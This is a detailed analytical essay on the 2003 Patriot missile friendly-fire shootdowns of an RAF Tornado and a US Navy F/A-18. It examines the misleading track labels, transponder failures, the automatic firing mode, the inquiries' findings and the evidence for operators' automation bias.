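All nine real missiles in the example were ballistic missiles, so they do not show how far a crew could trust the anti-radiation missile label that the Tornado received. That depends on how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq fired, which was probably none. The Board, the Ministry of Defence and Hawley report no Iraqi attack with one, and Hawley's tally of American engagements does not include one. Iraq could have fired one that the batteries missed or ignored, but this is unlikely because its air force was on the ground. No source states outright that Iraq fired none, so this is an inference, though a strong one.

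If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every label on a Patriot console that marked a track as one was false, even if the classifier rarely made mistakes.

The only anti-radiation missile known to have been fired at a Patriot battery was the F-16 pilot's HARM. None of the accounts reports how the computer labelled it. An anti-radiation missile label would have been correct about both the type of weapon and the danger to the battery, even though a friendly pilot fired it. Coalition aircraft may also have fired such missiles at Iraqi radars, and a Patriot radar could have tracked some of them and labelled them correctly.

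The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known the final count, since the war was only days old. But if someone had told the crew that Iraqi aircraft were not flying, it would have had a reason to doubt the symbol. Over the whole war, American crews fired at ten tracks that they took for ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The Tornado was the only track labelled as an anti-radiation missile that they fired at.

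## The Tornado labelled an anti-radiation missile

The Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. According to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006), its crew had been attacking targets in south-west Baghdad. The Royal Air Force puts the shootdown at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, which was 11:48 p.m. GMT on March 22, so accounts differ on the date.

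### The flight home

Ground staff had checked the jet's IFF before the crew started the engines and found that it worked. They checked only Mode 4, in line with the procedures of the time. The Ministry of Defence writes that on the way back into Kuwaiti airspace the crew noted during their usual checks that the IFF switches were in the right positions.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado's pilot, Kevin Main, began to descend towards the base, from 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). As the jet started down, its track met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the missile symbol appeared on the crew's screen. The crew challenged the track by IFF, got no reply and launched in self-defence. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Main and his navigator, David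 Williams, died instantly, and neither had begun to eject.

If The Times is right about the starting height, the jet had descended only about 5,000 feet when it was hit. The labelling, the challenge, the launch and the interceptor's flight all happened during that first part of the descent.

The battery's position is less certain. The Times places it on the border between Kuwait and Iraq, about 16 miles from the jet when the missile hit. BBC News gives 16 miles as the distance from the jet to its base, so one of them may have misapplied the figure. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis that reanalyses the accident from published reports, puts the battery near Camp Doha, a US Army headquarters in Kuwait, but cites no source for this. The British summary mentions Camp Doha only as the land commander's base.

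### A transponder that failed without warning

The British board of inquiry concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. It thought the most likely explanation was a power supply failure, because some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The Times describes a warning light that should have come on but depended on the power that had failed. The board ruled out external damage and ruled out Williams having switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose.

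It is less clear when the IFF fault began. An RAF unit armed with Rapier short-range air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it did not report ZG710 or log a fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any challenge during the mission. According to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*, several radar units that tracked the raid reported afterwards that the IFF had not worked after takeoff. If so, other operators could have spotted the problem long before the descent, but nobody told the crew. McCarthy suggests that the Rapier unit may have had a fault of its own, failed to challenge the jet, or failed to notice that it did not answer.

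The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew of the failure. The board also found the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF misleading, but this matters less because Main and Williams had no reason to consult them.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

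That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the power failure. If the fault cut power to the whole transponder, the jet could not have answered a Mode 1 challenge, and loading the codes would not have saved it. SpaceWar describes a complete power failure and also writes that the battery should have picked up the jet's Mode 1 signal, but these claims are unlikely to both be true. The board refers more carefully to "certain power failures associated with the IFF", which could include a partial failure that spared Mode 1. Nobody had tested Mode 1 before take-off, so the ground check does not help settle whether it was working.

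### A battery without its own link

The battery was in Kuwait, but its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. The term does not refer to Patriot's automatic mode.

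The battery's missing link to its battalion affected the label in at least two ways. According to McCarthy, a battalion normally sends batteries their IFF codes over this link, so the crew would have had to get the codes some other way and type them in. The board said only that the lack of a link might have contributed to the difficulty with the codes. The link also carries identifications from other sensors, such as radar aircraft. Without them, the battery had only its own radar and interrogator, and both pointed to a missile.

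The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. This seems right, because some signs that the jet was friendly did not depend on its transponder. Planners knew a package of aircraft was coming home, and the first Tornado of the pair was presumably in the air nearby. The neighbouring battery had a data link and may have had some of this information. None of the published accounts reports whether that battery was tracking ZG710 or how its computer had classified the jet.

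McCarthy thinks the crew could not have asked headquarters in time, because both the question and the answer had to be relayed through another battery. He gives no figures for the delay. The ministry's summary does not mention the crew trying to ask.

McCarthy also writes that headquarters could have told the crew over the voice relay to narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and that the crew could have entered the new values at the console. If he is right, the criteria were broad partly because the battalion had left a setting unchanged, and someone could have corrected it before the war began. But he cites no source for this, and the board described the criteria only as "programmed into the Patriot computer".

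### The route home

ZG710 was following the coalition's published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem when the Patriot computer classified its descent as a missile's. Other aircraft, including the lead Tornado, must have flown similar descents that night, and Patriot did not shoot them down, probably because their transponders responded. This is an inference, since the ministry does not describe the other flights. It suggests that the launch required both a normal descent and a transponder that did not respond, in front of a radar that happened to be in the right place.

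McCarthy describes the approach as a "combat landing", in which a jet stays high until it is close to the base and then dives towards the runway. Such a dive would explain why the Tornado resembled a missile, but the ministry says only that the pilot had just begun a descent.

The board concluded that the jet might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and missile range. It blamed a breakdown in planning and communication. The air campaign had its headquarters in Saudi Arabia, while the Army's Patriots answered to the land commander in Kuwait. The two had liaison officers, but the procedures still routed aircraft through the battery's field of fire. At the 2006 inquest in Oxford, the coroner, Andrew Walker, criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path.

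### From the label to the launch

The self-defence rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on a track with this label, and the board accepted that they had followed the rules. But it found the rules "not robust enough" to prevent a friendly aircraft from being labelled a missile and then shot down.

The wording is slightly odd, because rules of engagement govern firing and the computer does the classifying. In a statement to Parliament on the day the summary came out, the junior defence minister likewise blamed the rules for failing to prevent a friendly aircraft without working IFF from being classified as a missile (Caplin, 2004). The rules could have required more than the label before a shot, such as confirmation from headquarters or a second source. Apparently the only further requirement was an IFF challenge, and an unanswered challenge was hardly independent evidence for this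 label.

Accounts of the crew's training differ but can all be true. The board called the crew "fully trained", Flight International (2004) describes them as newly trained, The Times calls them inexperienced, and the coroner found their training inadequate. They had completed the training the Army required, but it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. The Army's own investigators later criticised the training standard.

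The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, which supports the inference from the other accounts.

The crew's role in the launch is also unclear. The ministry writes that they launched the missile and had time to "decide whether to engage", which sounds like a human decision to fire. But Hawley, in his 2017 retrospective, reports that after the Tornado's loss commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing immediately. This implies that at least some batteries had been running in automatic mode with launchers ready. If this battery was one of them, the system would have fired unless the crew stopped it. No public account gives the battery's mode that night.

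### Would the label have changed?

The board found that a delay in firing would probably have changed the label. This finding bears more directly on track history than anything else the inquiry published, because it implies that the label was based on one short stretch of flight.

The board had the jet's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries, so it knew how the Tornado flew up to the moment of the hit. It could also safely predict what the jet would have done had it not been hit, since Main was following a published procedure to a known runway. How the computer would have responded is less certain, which may be why the board wrote "probably".

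The board did not say how long the crew would have had to wait, and the finding's value depends on this. If the jet would have changed course within the time available, the crew could have held fire safely. If the change would have come later, the crew would have had to let a supposed missile get close enough to hit them. The board's summary puts the probable reclassification next to the minute the crew had, which suggests that the board thought the reclassification would have come in time.

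The interceptor's flight gives one clue about the length of the delay, because the jet was still flying during that time and an operator can abort an interceptor in flight. None of the accounts mentions a change of label in that interval. The label may have held until the hit, in which case the wait would have had to be longer than the interceptor's flight. It may also have changed without anyone acting, or the computer may stop reconsidering a track once a battery has fired at it.

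Waiting, however, gives a crew new evidence, while a track history would have shown evidence the radar already had. The board's finding directly supports waiting, but it supports a track-history display only if the battery had been following the jet before the descent. In McCarthy's timeline, which he calls approximate, the battery detected the Tornado when it entered Kuwaiti airspace, and the computer classified it as a missile when it started to descend. The ministry confirms the classification on descent but not the earlier detection.

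If McCarthy is right, a history could have given the crew a reason for doubt as soon as the symbol appeared. The lead Tornado was nearby, though, which might still have made it harder to rule out that an aircraft had just launched a missile.

### One minute or ten seconds

The crew may not have had time to think. According to the board, they had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", but Hawley writes in his 2007 study that the timeline for an engagement decision in the Tornado's case was "less than 10 seconds".

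Hawley gives the ten-second figure in a single clause of a passage about how little time crews have against ballistic missiles. He cites no source and does not explain when the ten seconds began or ended. The Tornado is a strange example for his point, because the Patriot crew did not think it was a ballistic missile. But he had read documents from the classified Army inquiries, so the number may well come from them.

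The two figures are consistent if the minute was the time the crew had before the last safe moment to launch and the ten seconds was the time they took. This reading fits a crew trained to fire early. It also fits the board's complaint, since there would be little point in criticising a crew for not waiting if they had used all their time. The jet's descent, which The Times describes as rapid, offers some support too. At an assumed 6,000 feet a minute, the pilot would have lost the 5,000 feet in about 50 seconds. Those 50 seconds had to include the interceptor's flight, so the crew would have fired well before their minute was up. At half that rate, the descent would have taken about 100 seconds, and the argument would be much weaker.

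The two times may also have been measured from different points, such as when the symbol appeared and when the IFF challenge failed. Or Hawley may have been wrong. Read naturally, his words describe the time available, which contradicts the board. The board's figure deserves more weight because it comes from an official inquiry into this accident that had witness statements and recorded data. It is still more likely that the ten seconds were the time used, but no public document confirms this.

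Later writers have exaggerated the shorter figure. ARI's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, an advocacy group's article on human control of weapons, gives the operator under ten seconds "from target detection to kinetic contact". Hawley did not write that, and it is hardly possible. To cover the 16 miles reported by The Times in ten seconds, an interceptor would have had to average 5,760 miles an hour from a standing start, and there would have been no time left for the challenge or the decision.

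The Times equates the 16 miles with one minute's flying time, which implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound. A Tornado descending to land would have been flying much slower. At 500 miles an hour it would have needed almost two minutes, so if the distance is right, the Patriot crew may have had more time than they or the newspaper thought. Perhaps the figure was calculated for a supersonic missile, which could have covered the distance in a minute.

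The lessons of the accident depend on which figure is correct. If the crew had only ten seconds, they could not realistically wait for a new label, and any help had to be on the screen already. If they had a minute and used ten seconds of it, the accident had more to do with their trust in the label and less to do with a shortage of time.

### Findings and recommendations

US Central Command announced the findings of its investigation on May 14, 2004, the same day the British published theirs. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, the US investigation found that the Patriot crew fired believing they were defending themselves, and that they followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. It attributed the error to the failure of the jet's transponder.

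The two inquiries agree about the crew but give different weight to the causes. The published American account attributes the shootdown to a fault in the British aircraft. The British board listed that fault among eight groups of factors, most of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. The finding of no negligence does not show that the rules were adequate, since a crew can follow inadequate rules correctly. Walker, the coroner, called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and recorded a narrative verdict, which describes how someone died without choosing a standard category such as accident.

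The British inquiry took 12 months, against a target of 14 weeks. The *Twenty-First Report* of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, attributes the delay partly to the board's wait for a study of the jet's IFF by QinetiQ, a defence research company. The board also had trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read, according to the report. The board praised the US Army's help and wrote that its picture would have been less accurate without it.

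The board made 12 recommendations, and the ministry published five. In those, the board asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, closer coordination between the people who planned and ran the use of airspace, and use of the report in the wider review of the war. It also wanted the US investigators to have its full report, and British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did. The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft pass an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure, and that the air operations centre review its liaison with the other forces.

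The board's published recommendations do not include narrowing Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, although the board had criticised those criteria more sharply than anything else. One of the seven unpublished recommendations may have done so. But Patriot's software belonged to the US Army, and a British board could not change the label, though it could fix the Tornado's warning light.

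## The F/A-18 and the ballistic missile label

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby. The computer still classified and ranked tracks, but it could not launch an interceptor until a unit brought at least one launcher back to ready status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" at each target before the system fired.

The standby practice put a person back into the firing sequence, but that person did not authorise a shot at a particular target, as an operator does in semi-automatic mode. The operator changed a launcher's status, and the computer then fired at whatever target it already had waiting. An order to ready a launcher did not mention a target or sound like an order to shoot. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, such an order led to the death of Lieutenant Nathan White.

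### The battalion at Karbala

The Patriot battalion involved was the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which Riggs had accompanied in Kuwait. By April 2 it was near the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the route to Baghdad, protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north. Prewar intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

The battalion knew about false missile tracks before the invasion, when Riggs's team saw them on its screens in Kuwait. Once, a Raytheon employee threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, and the company's trainer said that he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice. According to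 the Army briefing that leaked from Fort Bliss, a battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

The crews therefore had reason to doubt a missile symbol, but also to fear it because of the threat of chemical attack. A soldier in the control van of another unit, which shot down the first Iraqi missile on March 20, told the reporters of wondering at first whether the missile was real.

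### From the track to the launch

Just after midnight on April 2, White and another F/A-18C pilot were flying south after a bombing mission. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes the events in a paper on human control of weapons. An E-3C, a long-range radar aircraft, tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but it listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3C's. Patriot then classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.

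According to Central Command's summary, as Ricks reports it, one battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the information and coordination central, whose staff designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target.

Riggs identifies the targeted battery as Echo. His sources said that the symbol on its screens indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and that the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's position. They described the symbol as highly credible and unlike any false track they had seen.

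Besides the label, the console apparently showed the crew when several batteries agreed, which would have worked as an informal measure of confidence. The label was wrong, but according to Central Command, the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same missile.

The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. CNA puts the launch a few seconds after the order. If the battalion was using a review period like the one in the 1987 manual, that period was either very short or had run out while the launchers were on standby.

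It is less clear that the director did not mean to fire. Ricks writes that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the summary quoted by NBC News, the order was to bring the targeted battery to "launch status", after which two interceptors launched. That fits Hawley's version. But in the same passage, the staff needed to "quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they expected to shoot very soon. The director may have been preparing for a launch that everyone at the command post expected, without meaning it to happen at that moment. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not describe the procedures.

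Navy officials told White's father that his son had radioed that he saw two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds. The wreckage fell into a lake west of Karbala, and searchers recovered his body on April 12. In the van, the screen indicated that the interceptors had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the crew was euphoric.

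According to Riggs's sources, the crew of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw the other F/A-18's symbol change suddenly from unknown to ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were farther to the rear and had more time, so their officers waited and examined the flight data. They did not fire, and the jet returned to its carrier.

The next day, Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once, at a time when the battery had lost contact with the command post. It had the authority to fire but held back because its officers no longer trusted the system. (Hawley writes that the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire after White's death, so either that order had not yet reached Echo or Riggs's sources were mistaken.)

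These are the best public examples of operators overriding a missile label. They rest on unnamed sources, and the circumstances differed from those of the fatal launch. Alpha had more time, and by the next day Echo had presumably learned what it had hit.

### A mislabelled jet or a false track

Public accounts disagree about what Patriot was tracking when it displayed a ballistic missile. In one version, the track was White's jet, which the computer mislabeled. In the other, the track did not correspond to any real object, and the interceptors hit the jet because it was nearby.

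The Defense Science Board says Patriot fired at an aircraft it had classified as an attacking ballistic missile. Hawley likewise wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he instead described a false track, which he attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no missile there, and the seeker picked up the F/A-18, which Hawley describes as "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

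He does not explain the change. His 2007 sentence comes from a short background passage, so "misclassified" may have been shorthand. But he had read documents from the inquiries by then, so he was not simply correcting an outsider's mistake.

Central Command's summary supports the explanation that the batteries mislabelled the jet itself. Ricks reports that, according to the summary, both batteries detected the plane and took it for a missile, and neither Ricks nor NBC News mentions interference or a false track. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the summary does not explain how operators could mistake a plane for something much faster. An investigator who knew that interference had corrupted the track might still have written that a battery had mistaken the plane for a missile.

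CNA's account is more specific and also describes the computer relabelling a jet it was already tracking. It cites a 2005 study by Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst who had briefed the Board on Patriot's performance in the war, so CNA and the Board are probably not independent sources.

A detail in Riggs's account also favours the explanation that a jet was mislabelled as a missile. He reports that the command post's screen showed one ballistic missile and one unknown target. Two jets were in the air, so if the missile had been an extra, false track, the screen should also have shown two unknown targets. But the radar may have tracked the jets as one object if they were flying close together, or Riggs's sources may have left something out. His sources were not always reliable. He reports in one passage that the Tornado appeared as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile,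 but the British inquiry found that it was labelled an anti-radiation missile.

The mislabelling is hard to explain mainly because of the jet's speed. Riggs puts Iraqi missiles at up to three times the speed of sound, and an F/A-18 flying home would have been much slower. A classifier that relies on flight profile should not confuse the two unless its measurements are wrong.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, a physicist and missile defence critic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the false tracks came from pairs of Patriot radars following the same aircraft. A pulse from one radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the other radar slightly later than that radar's own echo. The receiving radar treats it as an echo from a second object, farther away in the same direction.

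In Postol's example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels about 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves that distance to account for the pulse's trip out and back, so the false object appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. It also appears higher, because it lies farther along the same upward line from the radar. If a jet is 20 kilometres from the radar and 10 kilometres up, the false object appears 35 kilometres away and 17.5 kilometres up. Postol calculates that at some heights and distances, the false object's altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of an Iraqi short-range missile.

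His idea could reconcile the two accounts. If he is right, the jet produced the false missile, so an operator or investigator could reasonably have said that Patriot mistook the jet for a missile. The hit would also be less of a coincidence, because an interceptor launched near the receiving radar and headed for the false object would fly roughly toward the jet, and its seeker would then have a real target in view. The radar may have attached the false echoes to the jet's existing track, which would explain why the screen showed one missile and one unknown target.

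Postol calls this a guess. He used estimated battery positions and did not reconstruct White's flight. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly article on software in military accidents, gives much the same explanation for the F/A-18. It attributes the "ghost tracks" to closely spaced Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft, and rules out such tracks as a cause of the Tornado's loss. But it may not be independent confirmation, because it relies heavily on Hawley's work elsewhere in its account of Patriot.

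Central Command reported that operators thought they were all seeing the same missile, which counts against Postol's mechanism in this case. Under that mechanism, each radar would place its false object on its own line of sight through the jet. These lines spread apart beyond the jet, so two batteries would usually put their false missiles in different places, possibly several kilometres apart, whereas two batteries tracking the jet itself would agree on its position. If the positions matched closely, the track probably came from a real object. The agreement is much weaker evidence if operators relied on hearing that another battery also had a missile. No public document describes how closely the tracks matched.

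We may never know for certain whether the missile track came from the F/A-18. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and soldiers had complained to his team that the recorders often broke down and that spares were scarce. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, White's father put a copy of the accident report on a website, but the post does not describe the report's findings about the track. On the public evidence, it is more likely that the track came from the jet in some way, whether through bad classification or reflected pulses, than that it was unrelated. Otherwise, both the hit and the absence of a second aircraft on the screen would have to be coincidences.

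### What could have exposed the error

The source of the track matters because it determines what information would have helped the crew. The table lists what an operator would probably have found by checking, and all of its entries are inferences.

| Check | If the track was the jet | If the track was false |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and height data | Slow for a missile | Much like a missile's |
| Confidence figure based on flight profile | Probably low | Possibly high |
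| Track history | An unknown aircraft that became a missile | A missile with no earlier path, or a sudden jump in an existing track |
| Comparison with a different kind of radar | A friendly aircraft in the same place | Nothing in the same place |

Riggs's sources thought that the speed data would have helped. The soldiers could have pressed the tab for track amplifying data to see whether the target was flying like a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The data would have helped only if the track contained the jet's real speed. If interference had created a track with a missile's speed, the data would have reinforced the mistake. Alpha's officers did hold fire while they examined their data, which suggests that they saw something odd, though Riggs does not report what.

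A confidence figure has the same limitation. A low figure could show that a jet barely met the missile criteria, but a false track might still get a high one.

Another radar is a better check on a false track if it does not share the first one's problem. Suppose each battery wrongly shows a missile in one case out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong in one case out of a million. If half of the first battery's errors also occur at the second, both will be wrong in one case out of 2,000. These rates are invented, but they show why a second Patriot battery may add little when it has the same kind of radar and software and is tracking the same jet.

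The E-3C, a more independent source, had correctly identified the jet as friendly. CNA reports that this identification was available to the Patriot operator, who had not been monitoring it before the computer relabelled the jet. In this case, the Patriot track was not compared with information that had already reached the battalion. That comparison might have caught the error whether the "missile" was a mislabelled jet or a false track.

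### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal written rebuke from a general. According to Hawley, the reason was that the director failed to terminate the engagement. The board concluded that there was enough evidence at the time to terminate it after the missiles launched.

Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision by what people learned only later. He thought the reprimand was unwarranted. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, encouraged by their commanders and a widespread belief in Patriot's reliability.

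He is persuasive about the seconds after the launch. If White's jet went down less than ten seconds after he saw the interceptors leave, the director had about as long to realise that an order to get ready had caused a launch, find a reason to doubt a missile that two batteries had reported, and have someone abort the shot. The ten-second figure comes second-hand from White's father, but even twenty seconds would have been very little time.

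The director's conduct before the order is harder to excuse. CNA counts several errors of human judgment in the incident, including the operator's failure to examine the track before ordering the launchers to ready. That criticism does not rely on hindsight, because the information was available and the director could in principle have checked it. But its fairness depends on how long the director had, which no public account gives, and on whether the battalion had taught its officers that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. If it had not, the reprimand would have punished one officer for a gap in the standby practice.

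Hawley does not report whether the Army issued the reprimand. When Central Command released its summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman told Ricks that no disciplinary action was warranted and that there were no plans to punish anyone. She did not know the outcome of the review that had delayed the report, so it is unclear whether the review affected the decision.

White's father, who had flown in Vietnam, told Ricks that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon. NBC News' *Widow of Navy pilot sues over missile error* reports that her side cited the Army's investigation as showing that a "serious design flaw" in Patriot was the root cause of White's death.

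## What the Army and the Defense Science Board concluded

At least six American organisations investigated the Patriot friendly-fire incidents. The findings of the Army Inspector General and the Air Force do not seem to be public. The public sources appear to be two Central Command announcements, some phrases from the Army board of inquiry, the Army Research Laboratory's unclassified reports and the Defense Science Board's summary.

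Central Command's announcements deal mainly with the crews' conduct. The published accounts in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* and by NBC News mention no finding about training or console design.

### What the Army already knew

The Center for Army Lessons Learned briefing that Government Executive described in July 2003 came out before any of the investigations had reported, and it did not give a cause for the three incidents. According to the briefing, the Army already knew how unreliable Patriot's aircraft identification was, because units had positively identified too low a share of aircraft in past exercises and tests in the region. This was partly because each unit sends a radio challenge to any aircraft it needs to identify, and in the exercises so many challenges arrived that the transponders jammed.

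Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing director, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had exposed similar communications problems. In a 1995 report he had traced some of them to differences in the services' message formats and methods of matching tracks. A similar failure occurred in 2003, when Patriot's track of the F/A-18 was not matched with the radar aircraft's track of the same jet.

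The briefing also criticised the crews' skills. For 12 years the Army had trained tactical control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". This would have made a false label harder to catch, because an operator who has not been following the friendly aircraft nearby cannot compare a sudden missile symbol with what was there a moment earlier.

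The briefing recommended that units make every effort to "avoid autonomous fire units", which Government Executive took as advice against automatic mode. But the British Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" for a battery with no direct link to its headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado. If the Army meant the same thing, the advice was about isolated batteries, not the firing mode.

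### The Army board of inquiry

The Army's boards of inquiry focused mainly on the crews' actions. Hawley sometimes refers to one board and sometimes to several, and he does not name the senior officer who led the inquiry. Nearly everything publicly known about its conclusions comes from phrases he quotes.

The inquiry's best-known criticism is that training emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgment. Hawley and colleagues quote the inquiry's wording as "rather than high-level judgment" in their 2005 report, while Hawley gives it as "versus the exercise of high-level judgment" in his 2007 study. One version may be a paraphrase, or the inquiry may have used both.

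Hawley and colleagues explain that much of the training before the war taught soldiers to do Y when they saw X. This works for packing up, moving and setting up a battery, where the right steps rarely change, but it works badly for an air battle. The team watched crews learn the facts about air defence in a classroom and then learn which switches to press in a simulator, with little attention to working out what to do in a particular situation. A crew trained this way would know what a missile symbol meant and how to fire at it, but would have had little practice in deciding whether the symbol was correct.

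According to Hawley, the Army's evaluations did not reveal the weakness because they also tested routine drills. Both the crews that passed and their commanders believed the crews were ready for combat.

The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to put in the hands of crews "trained to such a limited standard", and asked the Army to look again at how much expertise the job required. *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's 2011 article in *Armed Forces Journal*, reports that the board also criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

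The same inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, which is hard to reconcile with its findings on training. If the Army had not taught its officers to question a track, a director who failed to stop an engagement within seconds showed a weakness the board had found in the whole force.

### Training crews to trust the system

Hawley also quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He gives no citation, so the quotation probably comes from the Army's secret reports. The British board published almost the same words but left out "without question". The British and American investigators may have drawn on the same material, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence.

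The Defense Science Board also wrote, independently of Hawley's project, that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. The Army had some reason to do so, since crews had to act fast and it believed that Patriot had performed well in 1991. Its mistake was failing to teach operators the limits of that trust, which by Hawley's account the Army's own tests had exposed.

The Army also gave this training to soldiers who had little experience to weigh against it. Hawley writes that the Army tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to key posts in the engagement control station and the battalion's command post. In his 2017 retrospective, he adds that after the 1991 war the Army reduced both the experience of its operating crews and their training. The Army may have thought those cuts were safe because it trusted the automation.

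### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Vane, then commander at Fort Bliss, sent an email asking, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described a Patriot operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The director of the Army Research Laboratory forwarded the email to Hawley with the comment "???". Hawley replied that Patriot crews had shot down aircraft they shouldn't have, and said he was not surprised.

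The laboratory's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley describes the method as a critical incident assessment, which drew on human-error research and case-study methods. The team read documents from the Army's inquiries, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observed Patriot crews in training and operations. It briefed Vane in October.

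According to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how the Army's air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were "almost inevitable", rather than another reconstruction of the launches. This made the project useful, because it looked at decisions made years before the war. But the team set out to explain an outcome that its sponsor already regarded as close to certain, and there were no comparable units without the suspected causes to check the explanation against.

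The team described a causal chain that began with "undisciplined automation", or automating functions without due regard for the consequences for the system's users. Operators get the tasks the machine can't handle. Hawley writes that Patriot's designers and testers paid little explicit attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and the machine would be together.

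Developers then failed to fix misclassification fully, and users, confident after 1991, did not press them to. Rote training and inexperienced crews followed. According to Hawley, by the time the war began, the conditions were in place for automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports. Affected operators monitor poorly and tend to do what the machine recommends.

Hawley writes that the operators' role changed gradually. Over 25 years, engineers added automation to deal with harder threats, and with each addition the operators controlled the system less and supervised it more. Neither their training nor the Army's procedures changed to match.

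The project's two main recommendations were that the Army rethink the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire, and that it develop more expert crews. Hawley's team deliberately asked for "expertise" rather than "training" because it wanted crews who could think critically about an unfamiliar situation, an ability that takes time as well as coaching to develop.

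### How strong is the case for automation bias?

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is the crews' conduct and the surrounding culture. Nobody has published how often Patriot crews accepted wrong labels compared with how often they rejected them. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that relying on automated decisions can make people less attentive to contradictory information. This could explain a launch only if the crew had information that contradicted the label.

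In the F/A-18 case, a radar aircraft reported that the jet was friendly. But by Ricks's account, the batteries and the command post had corroborated one another, so the staff were relying on colleagues as well as on the computer.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less evidence against the label to ignore. They could have waited or tried to ask headquarters, and a more sceptical crew might have done so. But nothing in the published record suggests that their equipment showed them any such evidence. They may have trusted the label too much, but it is harder to show that their trust was unreasonable given what they could see.

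The officers at Alpha Battery, who held their fire on the second F/A-18, presumably came from the same schools and culture as the crews that fired, but they had more time. This suggests that automation bias did the most harm when crews had little time to decide.

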